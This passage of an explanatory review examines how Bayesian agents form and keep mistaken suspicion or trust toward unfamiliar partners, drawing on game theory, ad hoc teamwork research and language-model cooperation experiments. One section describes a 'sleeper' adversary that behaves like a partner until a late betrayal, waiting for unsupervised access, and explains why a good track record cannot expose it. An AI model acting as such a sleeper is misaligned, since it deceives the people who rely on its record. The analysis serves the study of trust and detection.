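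If the newcomer is unchanged but a harmful act loses the host only half a point, a host that is certain it has met an adversary expects 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 points from opening, so it opens anyway. The newcomer responds by helping in 85% of rounds, and the host stops believing it is an adversary. The false belief about this reactive newcomer can therefore last only if the host acts on it. A false belief about a newcomer that always helps in 70% of rounds would last even with the smaller loss, but it would do no damage because the host would still open.

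The remaining condition is that the list omits a type that helps in 85% of rounds when the host is open and 60% when it guards. If included, that type would fit the guarded rounds perfectly, while "adversary" would lose 0.081 per round in log-likelihood. About 90 guarded rounds, on average, would then be enough to overturn odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of "adversary" and make opening worthwhile. Albrecht and colleagues allow any rule for behaviour, so the omission is due to whoever wrote the list, not to the method.

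The added type's predictions about an open host matter as well as its fit. A type that helps in 60% of rounds whatever the host does would also fit the guarded rounds perfectly. The host would stop believing in an adversary, but it would keep guarding because it would expect to lose 0.20 points per round by opening.

### How much depends on the model's simplicity

Giving the host more than two hypotheses helps a newcomer whose behaviour is steady. Suppose the host starts by treating every fixed help rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable. If a newcomer helps at a constant rate of 70%, the host will learn that rate and eventually stay open. The host therefore rejects newcomers with help rates between 66.7% and 74.2% only because its list of hypotheses is too short, which a designer can easily fix.

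The same host does no better with the reactive newcomer. If it guards, it correctly learns that the newcomer helps in 60% of rounds but wrongly concludes that opening would lose points. If it opens, it learns a rate of 85% and stays open. Both outcomes remain stable, although the host now has infinitely many hypotheses. It starts by guarding because it initially predicts only a 50% chance of help, and it opens once the acts of help number at least two more than twice the acts of harm. If it guards whenever the two options look equally good, it ends up guarding permanently in about 40% of runs, slightly more often than the host with two types.

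The seller in the example by Fudenberg and colleagues also considered every possible probability, and it could still settle on the wrong output. The complaint therefore solves the clumsy newcomer's problem but not the reactive newcomer's. The number of hypotheses matters less than whether any of them allows for the newcomer responding to the host.

A Bayesian host that plans ahead would see no reason to experiment with opening in this model, although practical learning algorithms usually include some experimentation. The host observes the newcomer's acts whether the host is open or guarded, and it thinks the newcomer behaves the same way in both cases. It therefore expects that opening would lose it points and reveal nothing that guarding does not.

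Suppose the designer forces the host to open in a random 10% of rounds. The newcomer helps in 85% of these and in 60% of the others, so the overall rate is 62.5%. "Adversary" still fits far better, and the log odds still fall by 0.39 per round instead of 0.47. Because both hypotheses ignore the host's choice, the host pools all its observations, and the few open rounds barely raise the overall rate. The host would have to open in about 57% of rounds to bring that rate up to the dividing line, all while convinced that it was dealing with an adversary. If the newcomer needed several open rounds in a row before it relaxed, opening at random would help even less.

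Thompson sampling doesn't solve the problem either. A host that used it would open with a probability equal to its belief that the newcomer is a partner. If that belief had wrongly fallen to 1%, the host would open in only 1% of rounds, so it would rarely run the experiments that could correct its mistake.

Exploration does work if the host keeps separate records of open and guarded rounds and forms separate beliefs about each. Suppose such a host gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that the newcomer, when trusted, would help at the adversary's rate of 40% rather than the partner's 95%. On average, about 19 open rounds would bring those odds to even. The host would expect to lose about 15 points over those rounds, at 0.80 points each, but would in fact gain about 10. Fudenberg and colleagues proved a general result for agents that treat what they learn from one action as uninformative about the others.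 If such an agent is patient enough, it has a positive probability of settling on any action that is the unique best choice under some best-fitting belief, provided the best-fitting hypotheses agree about that action's results. Openness meets these conditions here. The objection is therefore strong against hosts of this kind but weak against hosts that only add random experiments to a model in which their own conduct makes no difference.

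The newcomer might also explain itself, either by apologising for a harmful act or by telling the host that it would help more if the host stopped guarding. This is a serious objection because the model leaves out communication.

An apology is evidence that the newcomer is a partner only to the extent that partners are more likely than adversaries to apologise. After a harmful act in the first round, an apology keeps the host open only if it is more than 11 times as probable from a partner as from an adversary. A lower ratio is enough in the long run. If the reactive newcomer apologised after every harmful act, and each apology were more than 3.3 times as probable from a partner, the log odds would rise even while the host guarded, and suspicion would no longer be stable. For the newcomer that always helps 70% of the time, a ratio of 1.6 would be enough.

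How well an apology predicts an AI agent's next move depends on the agent. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The experimenters told two copies of the same model how the last round had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, both saw the other's decision and message, and both then chose whether to cooperate. After defecting against a cooperator, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised, and they then cooperated at rates of 0.96 and 0.99. Their apologies therefore predicted cooperation well, but the recipients cooperated at rates of only 0.66 and 0.46.

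An apology from either of the other two models was a weaker or misleading sign that cooperation would follow. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated at a rate of 0.73 when it had apologised for its own defection and 0.41 when it had not. These rates imply that an apology was less than four times as likely before cooperation as before defection, so it may or may not reach the ratio of 3.3 that the reactive newcomer would need. After rounds in which both sides had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated at a rate of 0.49 when it had apologised and 0.94 when it had not, so a host would have been wrong to take its apologies as a sign of goodwill.

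An apology may do more if the apologising agent also compensates the other side. In a second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let an apologising agent take over some of the other side's penalty points. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 or Gemini had defected against a cooperator and then compensated it, but not when Claude or Mistral had done so. The agents chose whether to apologise and compensate, so the experiments do not establish that either caused the cooperation. The experiments also covered only a single decision after an invented history, whereas a host in the model may have built up its suspicion over hundreds of rounds.

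In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let four small open-weight models exchange non-binding messages before play in four repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In most settings the messages made each agent's choices more persistent from round to round, though the effect varied widely with the model and the context. Greater persistence would help a pair that is already cooperating, but it could equally prolong the impasse between a host and a newcomer that have fallen into guarding and half-hearted help.

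Communication therefore weakens the result most where the host has good reason to think that adversaries would not send the same message, or would not accept the same loss to send it. The host's hypotheses must include that reason. If they describe only how often partners and adversaries help, the host has no basis for judging how often each apologises, and it will ignore or misread an apology.

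## What if the evidence that would clear the newcomer never arrives?

In the cases so far, the host saw everything the newcomer did but stayed suspicious because no type on its list described the newcomer. Suspicion can also last when the true type is on the list. The host may avoid the newcomer and so get no evidence, or its trusting and suspicious hypotheses may predict the same behaviour.

Suppose the host still considers two types of newcomer, a partner that helps in 95% of rounds and an adversary that helps in 40%. The host still gains one point from help and loses two from harm, and the newcomer really is the partner type. The only change is that when the host turns the newcomer away, it no longer sees what the newcomer does in that round.

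A host that looks one round ahead works with the newcomer as long as it puts the probability that the newcomer is a partner above 48.5%. If the host starts from even odds and the newcomer harms it in the first round, that probability falls to 1/13, or about 8%. The host then turns the newcomer away and gets no more evidence, so its estimate is still 8% a thousand rounds later.

Five per cent of partners have this bad luck in the first round. Others lose the host's trust a little later, because making up for an early harmful act takes three helpful ones. In total, the host permanently turns away about 16% of genuine partners. If the host could still watch them from a distance, it would eventually take them all back.

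### A belief that nothing contradicts

This is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs agree with everything agents observe but may be wrong about what they don't observe. Esponda and Pouzo point out that such an equilibrium does not require a wrong model.

While the host refuses contact, the record stays empty whatever type the newcomer is, so every type fits it equally well. The record therefore doesn't constrain the host's belief, and a probability of 30% for "partner" can last as long as one of 8% or one in a million.

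This suspicion lasts only because the host has stopped getting evidence, so any contact helps. If someone made the host work with the rejected partner, it would take about four rounds on average to bring the host from odds of 12 to 1 against "partner" back to willing cooperation. By contrast, with the newcomer that helped less when the host guarded, new evidence kept restoring the host's suspicion, and opening at random barely helped.

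### What a trial is worth

A choice between a familiar option and one you can learn about only by trying it is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine. For the host, working with the newcomer is like playing an unfamiliar machine, and working alone is like playing one that always returns zero.

Suppose the host gives "partner" a probability of 40%. The host would lose 0.14 points on average by working with the newcomer for one round. But the newcomer would help with probability 0.62, which would raise the host's belief to 61%, and the host would then expect to gain 0.21 points in each later round. If the newcomer did harm, the host would stop and get zero in later rounds. So the trial adds an average of 0.62 × 0.21 = 0.13 points for each round that follows. This makes up for the initial loss only if at least two rounds follow.

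A single trial is useless if no result could change the host's mind. At 8%, the host would need to see three acts of help in a row before it wanted to continue. It could plan up to three trials, stop at the first harm, and follow its usual rule if all three went well. The host would lose about one point on average during the trials, and the plan would be worthwhile if about 25 rounds remained.

Patience helps because the host can lose only a limited amount in a trial, while the benefit of finding a partner lasts as long as the two work together. A more patient host therefore gives up only on stronger evidence, which a true partner rarely produces. Suppose the host starts from even odds and gives up only when the odds against "partner" reach 100 to 1. Any record that brings it there is at least 100 times as probable from an adversary as from a partner, so a partner has at most a 1% chance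 of producing one.

Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, review earlier work showing that, in many settings, a patient enough agent will very probably learn enough to choose the best action if the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. In their own model, which has two hypotheses, the probability becomes one if the best action under each hypothesis also provides evidence. Refusing contact provides no evidence, so even a very patient host will lose a few partners.

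### Patience with the wrong list

When the agent's hypotheses leave out the true type, patience may not help. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack analyse an agent that chooses between a safe option and a risky one, whose payoffs vary around an unknown average. To use our own numbers, suppose the safe option pays 2 and the agent thinks the risky one averages either 10 or 0, when it actually averages 4, twice the safe payoff. Since 4 is closer to 0 than to 10, the evidence favours the pessimistic hypothesis, and the agent eventually abandons the risky option with probability one, however patient it is. If the true average were 6, the agent would have a positive chance of keeping the risky option forever.

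The same happens to the newcomer that consistently helps in 70% of rounds, because its behaviour fits "adversary" better. A patient host takes longer to turn this newcomer away, but eventually does, and then sees no evidence that could change its belief.

Patience can even make things worse. In another of their examples, a seller can charge a low, middle or high price. It thinks that either the low or the high price would earn 1 and the other would earn −3, but it doesn't know which is which. It expects the middle price to earn zero either way, so charging that price would reveal nothing. In fact, the low and high prices both earn −1.3 on average, and the middle price earns −0.3.

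When the seller charges the high price, its result of −1.3 is closer to −3 than to 1, so it starts to think the low price is best. When it charges the low price, it starts to think the high price is best. An impatient seller eventually becomes unsure enough to choose the middle price, which is in fact the best choice, and stays there. A sufficiently patient seller always thinks a little more experimenting will show which of the other two prices is right, so it switches between them forever and earns one point less per period than it would at the middle price.

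### People who stop looking

*Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) uses avoidance to explain biases in how people form impressions of one another. People are more likely to meet someone again if they liked them, so bad first impressions are more stable than good ones.

For example, suppose every meeting with a certain person is equally likely to be pleasant or unpleasant. Half of those who meet this person have an unpleasant first meeting and stay away. The other half return, and half of them then have an unpleasant second meeting. At that point, 50% of people have only a bad impression, 25% have a mixed one and 25% have only a good one. Denrell adds that bad first impressions are more likely to change when people see each other often anyway. He offers this as an explanation, so evidence that people behave this way has to come from elsewhere.

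*Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) models employers who are unsure how productive one group of workers is and learn by hiring from it. Employers who have good experiences hire more of the group, which corrects any excessive optimism, but those who have bad experiences hire fewer, so any excessive pessimism remains. The paper's online appendix simulates 10,000 employers whose initial beliefs are right on average. Those who think most highly of the group hire from it and learn the truth, while the others remain too pessimistic. This happens even though the employers plan ahead and consider the value of learning.

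Lepage also ran an online experiment in which participants acted as employers for 15 periods. In each period, they hired a worker from either a group of 150 or a group of 50, and their pay depended on how many puzzles that worker solved. The main version had 297 employers. A bad first hire from the smaller group reduced later hiring from that group by 0.62 workers, and a good first hire raised it by 0.73, compared with an overall average of 5.33.

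Another 148 employers received a bonus worth two solved puzzles whenever they hired from the smaller group. Among them, a bad first hire no longer reduced later hiring. This suggests that a bonus can keep employers learning after a bad start. But more than 60% of recruits gave up at the comprehension questions, and Lepage excluded employers who did not update their beliefs or who systematically updated them in the wrong direction. The results therefore describe people who learn roughly as the theory assumes.

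Real managers show a similar pattern. *Learning to Discriminate on the Job* (Benson and Lepage, 2025) covers over 27,000 managers and about a million workers at a large US retailer between 2009 and 2016. Benson and Lepage measured how well a hire had gone by how long the worker stayed and why they left. Managers who had bad experiences with black workers, especially early on, hired fewer black workers afterwards, and the effect persisted. First experiences alone reduced later black hiring by 7.3%, or about 1,000 hires a year, although good and bad experiences were distributed similarly for black and white workers.

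Another possible explanation is that prejudiced managers drove black workers away and would have hired fewer of them in any case. Such managers should have taken longer to hire their first black worker and had repeated bad experiences, but Benson and Lepage found neither pattern. Managers also did not seem to respond to the experiences of other managers in the same store, which could have corrected the impression left by their own. The study did not measure beliefs directly, and these managers still hired some black workers, though fewer, so they kept getting evidence at a slower rate.

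### Types that no observation separates

More contact does not help if two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. In the earlier example from Albrecht and colleagues, each D may make the other player switch to D permanently. As long as the agent plays C, it cannot tell whether the probability of a switch, λ, is 0.1 or 0.5.

The agent can learn about λ only by risking the other player's cooperation. Suppose it starts from even odds between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 and plays D until the other player switches. Each try without a switch multiplies the odds for λ = 0.1 by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The switch then divides those odds by five and ends the other player's cooperation, so the agent gets no more evidence about λ. If λ is really 0.1, there is a 27% chance that the switch comes within the first three tries and the agent favours 0.5 forever. If λ is really 0.5, there is a 12.5% chance that the switch comes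 later than that and the agent favours 0.1 forever.

A more troubling case is an adversary that behaves exactly like a partner until a late betrayal. We can call this type a sleeper. Before the betrayal, a sleeper and a partner give every action the same probability, so

Pr(partner | H) / Pr(sleeper | H) = P(partner) / P(sleeper)

however long and however good the record H is.

Suppose the host begins with 50% on "partner", 49% on the ordinary adversary and 1% on "sleeper". After 100 rounds of typical partner behaviour, it has practically ruled out the ordinary adversary. The probability of "sleeper" has therefore risen to about 2%, although the odds of "partner" against "sleeper" are still 50 to 1.

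Suppose that on one occasion a sleeper would certainly betray the host, while a partner would bring it the usual 0.85 points on average. At odds of 50 to 1, the host should go ahead only if it would lose less than 50 × 0.85 = 42.5 points from a betrayal. This limit is the same after 100 good rounds as after 100,000.

Predictions are still guaranteed to become accurate eventually, but perhaps only after the betrayal. How much a good record helps before then depends on what triggers the betrayal. If the sleeper has a 1% chance of betraying the host in each round, 100 rounds without betrayal raise the odds for "partner" by a factor of about 2.7. But if it is waiting for a particular opportunity, such as unsupervised access to something valuable, good behaviour without that opportunity doesn't help the host tell a sleeper from a partner. A host that never allows the opportunity will never get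 the evidence, just like the host that refuses all contact.

It is hard to say whether a designer should include such a type. A capable adversary has good reason to behave well until betrayal benefits it, so a host that ignores this possibility is easy to exploit. But a designer could also include a type that behaves badly at first and later becomes a reliable partner, and no record of bad behaviour would make that type less likely relative to an ordinary adversary. The evidence cannot settle how much weight to give either type. If the host's list includes sleepers, how much it trusts the newcomer when the stakes are high depends largely on its prior.

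### Distrust that ends by itself

*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) describes a situation in which distrust ends without new evidence of goodwill. Two groups take turns acting. Each group is either normal, meaning it prefers peace if the other side is peaceful, or bad, meaning it is always hostile. A friendly act sometimes looks hostile to the other side. In each period, a new member of one group acts after seeing only how the other side's latest act appeared. They do not know how or when any conflict began.

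A normal group that sees hostility usually responds with hostility, so a single misreading can start a conflict between two normal groups. Let b be the initial probability that the other group is bad and m the chance of misreading a friendly act. If one misreading is enough to start a lasting conflict, someone who sees hostility in period t should believe that the other group is bad with probability

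b / ( b + (1 − b)[1 − (1 − m)ᵗ] )

The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one misreading has occurred by then. It grows with time, so a conflict becomes weaker evidence that the other group is bad.

For example, let b be 20% and m 5%. Peace gives each side 1 point, mutual hostility gives zero, and a friendly act that meets hostility loses 1 point. A normal group then acts in a friendly way if it thinks the probability that the other side is bad is below 47.4%. After seeing hostility, a group puts this probability at 83% in period 1, but at only 45% by period 7. It therefore acts in a friendly way, and if the other side is normal and reads the act correctly, peace returns until the next misreading.

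Making misreadings rarer helps only modestly, because hostility then becomes stronger evidence of a bad opponent and the groups wait longer before trying again. If m falls to 1%, a fifth of its earlier value, they try again every 30 periods instead of every 7. Between two normal groups, acts then appear hostile in about 14% of periods, down from 18%.

This recovery can depend on whether both players see when an accident happens, not just on whether they know that accidents happen. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) studies two players who remember everything they have seen. Normal players eventually reach lasting peace with probability one if both can see when a misreading occurs, but the conflict can be permanent if only the player who misreads an act knows how it looked.

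With the same numbers as before, suppose the second player misreads the first player's opening act. The second player now gives "bad" a probability of 83% and responds with hostility. The first player doesn't know about the misreading, only that there have been two chances for an accident, so it gives "bad" a probability of 72% and becomes hostile too. Because it remembers when the hostility began, the number of accidents that could explain it doesn't grow with time. From then on, each player expects hostility from a normal opponent as well as a bad one, so further hostility leaves their beliefs at 83% and 72%.

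## How well do agents work with partners outside their set of types?

A false belief about a partner does damage only if it leads the agent to act wrongly. In the earlier model, a host that lost just half a point from each harmful act opened up even when it was certain it had met an adversary, so its mistake did no damage. Albrecht and colleagues worked out more generally when an agent can complete a task even if all its hypothesised types are wrong.

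### Harmless errors and permanent failure

In their example, two players each choose left (L) or right (R) in every round. The second player alternates, starting with L. The first player runs HBA and must match the second player's action once. It considers two types, one that always plays R and one that repeats L, R, R. Each type predicts only about half of the second player's actions correctly. But both correctly predict R in the second round, so the first player completes the task by then, whatever it believes about the two types.

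Now suppose the agent's only hypothesis is a type that plays R, L, R, L. This type is wrong in every round, so the agent always chooses the opposite of what the second player chooses. It never completes the task, although it expects to succeed each time. (This assumes that the type allows for rare slips. Its posterior then stays at one forever, because it has no competitor.)

Albrecht and colleagues call a set of hypothesised types critical if it can permanently trap an agent in a group of states where the task is unfinished, even though each state offers an action with a real chance of leading to completion and the agent believes this. A type can be critical even if its predictions are usually right. If the players could complete the task only in every tenth round, a type that predicted the other nine correctly and the tenth wrongly would still prevent the agent from ever completing it.

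To measure what wrong types cost, Albrecht and colleagues compare the agent with an ideal one that always knows the other players' types. Both receive a payoff of one for completing the task and nothing otherwise. There are four possible guarantees, each stronger than the one before:

| If the ideal agent | then the real agent | provided that |
|---|---|---|
| has some chance of completing the task | also has some chance | it takes only actions that could truly lead to completion |
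| is certain to complete it | is also certain to | it enters only states that the ideal agent might enter |
| completes it with at least a given probability | does so with the same probability | it takes only actions that the ideal agent might take |
| does so within a given number of steps | does so within the same number | the two processes are bisimilar |

The first three also require that the set of types is not critical. The third is exact only if the agent doesn't mind how long the task takes. An agent that prefers to finish early may have a somewhat different chance of success than the ideal agent.

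Two processes are bisimilar if we can sort the task's states into groups such that, from any state in a group, both agents have the same probability of moving to each group. Finished and unfinished states must be in separate groups. The agents can take different actions. For example, one might carry a box around the left side of a pillar and the other around the right, if both routes take equally long and are equally likely to succeed.

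Albrecht and colleagues point out that existing model-checking algorithms can test for bisimilarity. But the test needs a description of the ideal process, which depends on the partner's true type, so a designer can run it in advance only for partners whose behaviour is known.

The guarantees also leave out any loss from trusting the wrong partner, because the analysis of task completion has no penalty for harmful acts. The earlier host guarded because of that penalty. Suppose the host were instead rewarded only for finishing a job that needed one act of help from the newcomer. It would keep trying even if it were certain the newcomer was an adversary that helps 40% of the time, and it would soon finish.

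### The right type, learned too late

An agent may also do badly even if it finds the true type quickly. Albrecht and colleagues found this in the experiment on priors mentioned earlier. They used 78 repeated games in which two players each have two actions and rank the four possible outcomes. In 21 of the games, both players like the same outcome best.

One player ran HBA with ten hypothesised types, consisting of the other player's true type and nine that the researchers generated at random. Some types tried to lead the other player towards a particular pattern of play or follow it there. Others were small decision trees or neural networks. The researchers compared ten automatic methods of setting the prior, and played each game ten times against each of three kinds of opponent, for 100 or 10,000 rounds. (For the two kinds that tried to learn HBA's behaviour, they left out games in which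 the opponent had one action that was always best.)

HBA often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases after fewer than 20, but its prior still significantly affected its long-run payoffs. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the other player adapted to those moves, which changed the course of the game. For instance, one type switches permanently to its safest strategy if the other player ever departs from a required pattern. If HBA's prior leads it to break the pattern in the first round, it faces that strategy in every later round, even if it identifies the type by the fifth.

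This effect shrank if HBA planned far enough ahead to find a way to recover from a bad start. Planning only a little further ahead could make the effect larger, because HBA then accounted for differences between types that mattered later in the game, and its prior over those types had more influence on its first moves.

Some priors consistently did better than giving every type the same probability. HBA's own payoffs rose when it favoured types with which it could earn a lot. When it favoured types that would earn a lot for themselves, the other player's payoffs, the total payoff and the fairness of the division all rose. The prior could not change the other player's type, so these gains came from how HBA behaved before it had identified that type. An agent meeting a stranger may therefore have reason to begin by acting on a generous assumption, even if another assumption would be more accurate.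 In these games, however, the true type was always among those HBA considered.

### The right type, the wrong response

Even a correct classification is not enough if the agent has learned the wrong response to the type. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, showed that the response that looks best for a type as a whole can be the worst one for every individual of that type. They illustrate this with a well-known medical study of two treatments for kidney stones:

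| | Recovered after open surgery | Recovered after closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% of 87 patients | 87% of 270 patients |
| Large stones | 73% of 263 patients | 69% of 80 patients |
| All patients | 78% of 350 patients | 83% of 350 patients |

Open surgery was better for both groups but looks worse overall, because most of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat. If both treatments had been given to the same mix of patients, the recovery rates would have been about 83% for open surgery and 78% for closed.

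An agent makes this mistake if it treats "patients with kidney stones" as one type and learns from the totals. Similarly, a host could wrongly conclude that openness fails with a certain class of newcomer because it had mostly been open with the least reliable of them. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the totals are still misleading.

Xing and colleagues tested this in a game where two predators hunt four prey. The agent chose among four strategies, one of which was best with every teammate. By changing which teammates appeared most often in training, the researchers could make four existing methods prefer a worse strategy. When the agents watched a teammate for 15 steps instead of five, most of these methods chose the best strategy about 10% more often, but remained about 40% behind a method that corrects for the uneven mix of teammates. The correction requires the agent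 to know, during training, which individual teammate it is working with.

### Partners close to a known type

If the true type is missing but a similar one is on the list, the agent might lose little by treating the partner as the similar type. Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, proved a bound on this loss. They describe each type by a set of numbers, such as how much a user values each of two fruits, so that types can be close together or far apart. If the agent plays the best response to a type at distance ε from the true one, its total reward is below the best possible by at most

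εαr / (1 − γ) + I √(2βε) r / (1 − γ)²

Here r is the largest reward in one step and γ is the discount factor. α limits how quickly rewards change from one type to another, and β does the same for the partner's behaviour, measured by KL divergence. I lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the partner's actions affect what happens next.

The bound approaches zero as the types become identical, but it can be very loose. If r, α, β and I are all 1 and γ is 0.99, as in their experiments, the agent can earn at most 100 points in total. At a distance of 0.01, the first term is 1 and the second is about 1,414, so the bound is far larger than any possible loss. It falls below 100 only at distances under about 0.00005. If the partner's actions have no effect on what happens next, I is zero, and at a distance of 0.01 the agent loses at most one point out of 100.

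In practice the method did much better than this. Ghosh and colleagues simulated an assistant that helps a user collect fruit on a small grid without getting in the user's way. They tested it with 441 simulated users, who valued each of the two fruits at anything from −1 to +1. One version was trained on users whose values for each fruit were spaced 0.25 apart, so only 25 of the test users were in its training set. It inferred users' values from their moves, and its worst results were much better than those of assistants that used one fixed strategy for everyone. Its inferences were sometimes far off, usually because users with different values behaved alike, but it still outperformed the fixed strategies in those cases.

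These users were new but never very different from those in training, and they ignored the assistant when choosing their moves. The newcomer that helps less when the host guards is very different from the partners in training, and it responds to what the host does.

An earlier test used less similar partners. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2017) introduced PLASTIC, an algorithm that reuses what an agent has learned from previous teammates. One version keeps models of their behaviour and plans with whichever models fit the new team. The other keeps a ready-made strategy for each earlier team and chooses among these. The researchers tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unknown teams in a pursuit game and seven in simulated robot soccer, written by independent developers who had not tried to make them alike. PLASTIC still found similarities it could use, and adapted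 quickly.

Barrett and colleagues also define a score for how well an agent knows its teammates. Perfect predictions score 1, treating all actions as equally likely scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. For the newcomer that helped in 70% of rounds, a host that is certain of "adversary" and predicts 40% scores about −0.02, while one that is certain of "partner" and predicts 95% scores about −0.66. The second host's overconfidence gives it a much lower score, but it makes the better decision because opening to this newcomer is worthwhile.

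PLASTIC's success also depended on assuming that all teammates share the agent's goal, and the host cannot assume this. PLASTIC's predictions of a teammate's moves could be wrong, but it could not classify the teammate as an adversary.

### Agents that learn from records of play

Newer agents often have no written list of types. In-context reinforcement learning trains a neural network on records of other agents learning or playing. The network then adapts to a new situation using its own record of play, without any change to its weights. The partners in its training data take the place of the list. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents adapt to unfamiliar teammates.

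The researchers used OvercookedV2, a cooking game for two players who see only the area around them. The recipe changes after each successful delivery, and delivering the wrong dish loses points. The training data came from games with 80 teammates that had learned to play by reinforcement learning. For the test teammates, the researchers wrote four families of simple programs, with five variants each. These programs typically chose a different action from the training teammates in more than half of all situations.

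Three kinds of agent took the test. Algorithm Distillation imitates the whole course of another agent's learning, from beginner to expert. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) looks at a sample of play and predicts what an expert would do. An offline version of a system called AMAGO tries to maximise the reward directly. Their average scores were hardly better than those of an agent that moved at random, and in unfamiliar kitchens they were worse:

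| Test | Algorithm Distillation | DPT | Offline AMAGO | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New teammates, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New teammates, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Most of these points came from teammates that could cook without help. With the most self-sufficient family, Algorithm Distillation and DPT scored 40 in four of the six familiar kitchens, but random moves scored between 35 and 40 there. With the family that needed the most help, both methods scored zero in the same four kitchens. In a fifth kitchen they scored −18.0 and −23.4, worse than random moves, which scored zero.

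The agents' scores also stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same teammate. Jing and colleagues tried larger networks and records of up to 10,000 steps, but the agents did not clearly adapt with either. Showing the agents what their teammates did had mixed effects. In the worst kitchen, with the neediest teammates, it raised Algorithm Distillation's score from −18.0 to −2.2, but scores did not improve over time.

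Missing types may not fully explain the poor adaptation. In another test by Jing and colleagues, the new teammates had learned by reinforcement learning, like those in the training data, and the agents scored somewhat better but still barely adapted. They seem to have learned almost nothing from the evidence about their teammates, whereas a Bayesian host with the wrong list of types becomes certain of something false. Jing and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to infer the teammate's policy, though they measured scores and not beliefs. All the teammates followed fixed policies in a single game, so the results don't cover partners that react to how an agent treats them.

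### Language models and their own copies

Language models can talk to each other, which gives them a way to resolve misunderstandings. *The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the cells hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, but could communicate in any way they liked. For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both partial maps.

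Nearly all the models did reliably worse with a copy of themselves than alone. A copy is about as familiar as a partner can be, so unfamiliar behaviour can't explain the drop. In one dialogue between two copies of Grok-3, one gave the row first in coordinates and the other gave the column first. Agreeing on the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) did not reveal the problem, because those coordinates mean the same cell in either order. As with types that no observation separates, the agents could not tell the two conventions apart until they discussed a cell whose row and column numbers differed.

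The researchers also paired OpenAI's o3 with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. The pair scored 0.77 out of 1 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when the weaker model did. If the weaker model opened with a vague description, o3 tended to imitate its style instead of proposing a clearer description. In another test, o3 wrote only the opening message before a second copy of the weaker model took over, and this alone improved the result substantially. As in the 78 games, what happened before the partners understood each other had lasting effects.

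Two copies of the same model were also less likely to disagree than two different models, with 0.6 times the odds of a conflict. Disagreement was not always harmful. Grok-3-mini challenged its partners' mistakes and did well with several partners. The models date from 2025 and current ones are much stronger, so the gap may have changed. The study also didn't test whether a model would mistake a confused partner for a hostile one, because both agents always wanted to solve the maze.

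### When a teammate may be hostile

Shen and How (2021), in *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent in much the same position as the host. It meets another agent that may be an adversary, a neutral party or a teammate, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which. Shen and How modelled the other agent's behaviour by letting simulated agents learn from playing each other, and trained the agent against several such models so that it would not rely too closely on any one. The agent made better decisions than the alternatives they tested, including against adversaries it had not met in training.

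A team can perform well against new adversaries without being able to recognise new kinds of teammate. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, go further and let a team prepare for a continuous range of adversaries with different aims. If a host like ours added adversaries to its list of types without adding cooperators, it could wrongly suspect newcomers more often. Suppose we add a subtler adversary, which helps in 60% of rounds, to the host's usual two types. The host then classes a newcomer as an adversary if it helps in less than about 82% of rounds, up from about 74%, because the subtle adversary fits a fairly good cooperator better than the ideal partner does.

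Alves, Varma and colleagues (2024), in *It Is Among Us*, looked for a hidden impostor in a team of agents collecting boxes on a grid. Their method, Bayesian Adversary Estimation (BAE), simulates the game many times, each time casting one of the teammates as an impostor that tries to reduce the team's reward. This gives an estimate Q(a) of how well the team would do after each of the impostor's possible actions. The method then takes

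1 − Q(a) / Σ Q(a′)

as the likelihood that an impostor would choose action a, where the sum runs over all its actions. In their example, the estimates are 0.89 for going left and 0.32 for going right, so the likelihoods are 0.265 and 0.735. If one of three teammates goes right and the others go left, the probability that the first is the impostor rises from a third to nearly 60%.

This formula leaves out how likely an honest teammate is to take the same action. This amounts to assuming that honest teammates choose all actions equally often, so an honest but clumsy teammate attracts suspicion. Suppose there are only two teammates, both honest, and the likelihoods are the same in every round. If one goes right in 40% of rounds and the other in 30%, after 50 rounds the expected evidence favours the clumsier one being the impostor by about 160 to 1.

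In the experiments, the evidence was much weaker than this. Alves and colleagues measured the average probability that each method gave to the true impostor, over 50 runs. They also tested AGA, a type-based method that adjusts the parameters of its hypothesised types to fit what it sees. AGA's list contained a simple model of an impostor and some friendly types, but not the true types of the friendly teammates. The first column of results is for BAE when it knew its teammates' types, and the second is for a combination of BAE and AGA that did not:

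| Scenario | Chance level | BAE, types known | BAE with AGA, types unknown | AGA alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, two suspects | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Larger grid, two suspects | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Four suspects, mostly solo tasks | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Four suspects, mostly joint tasks | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

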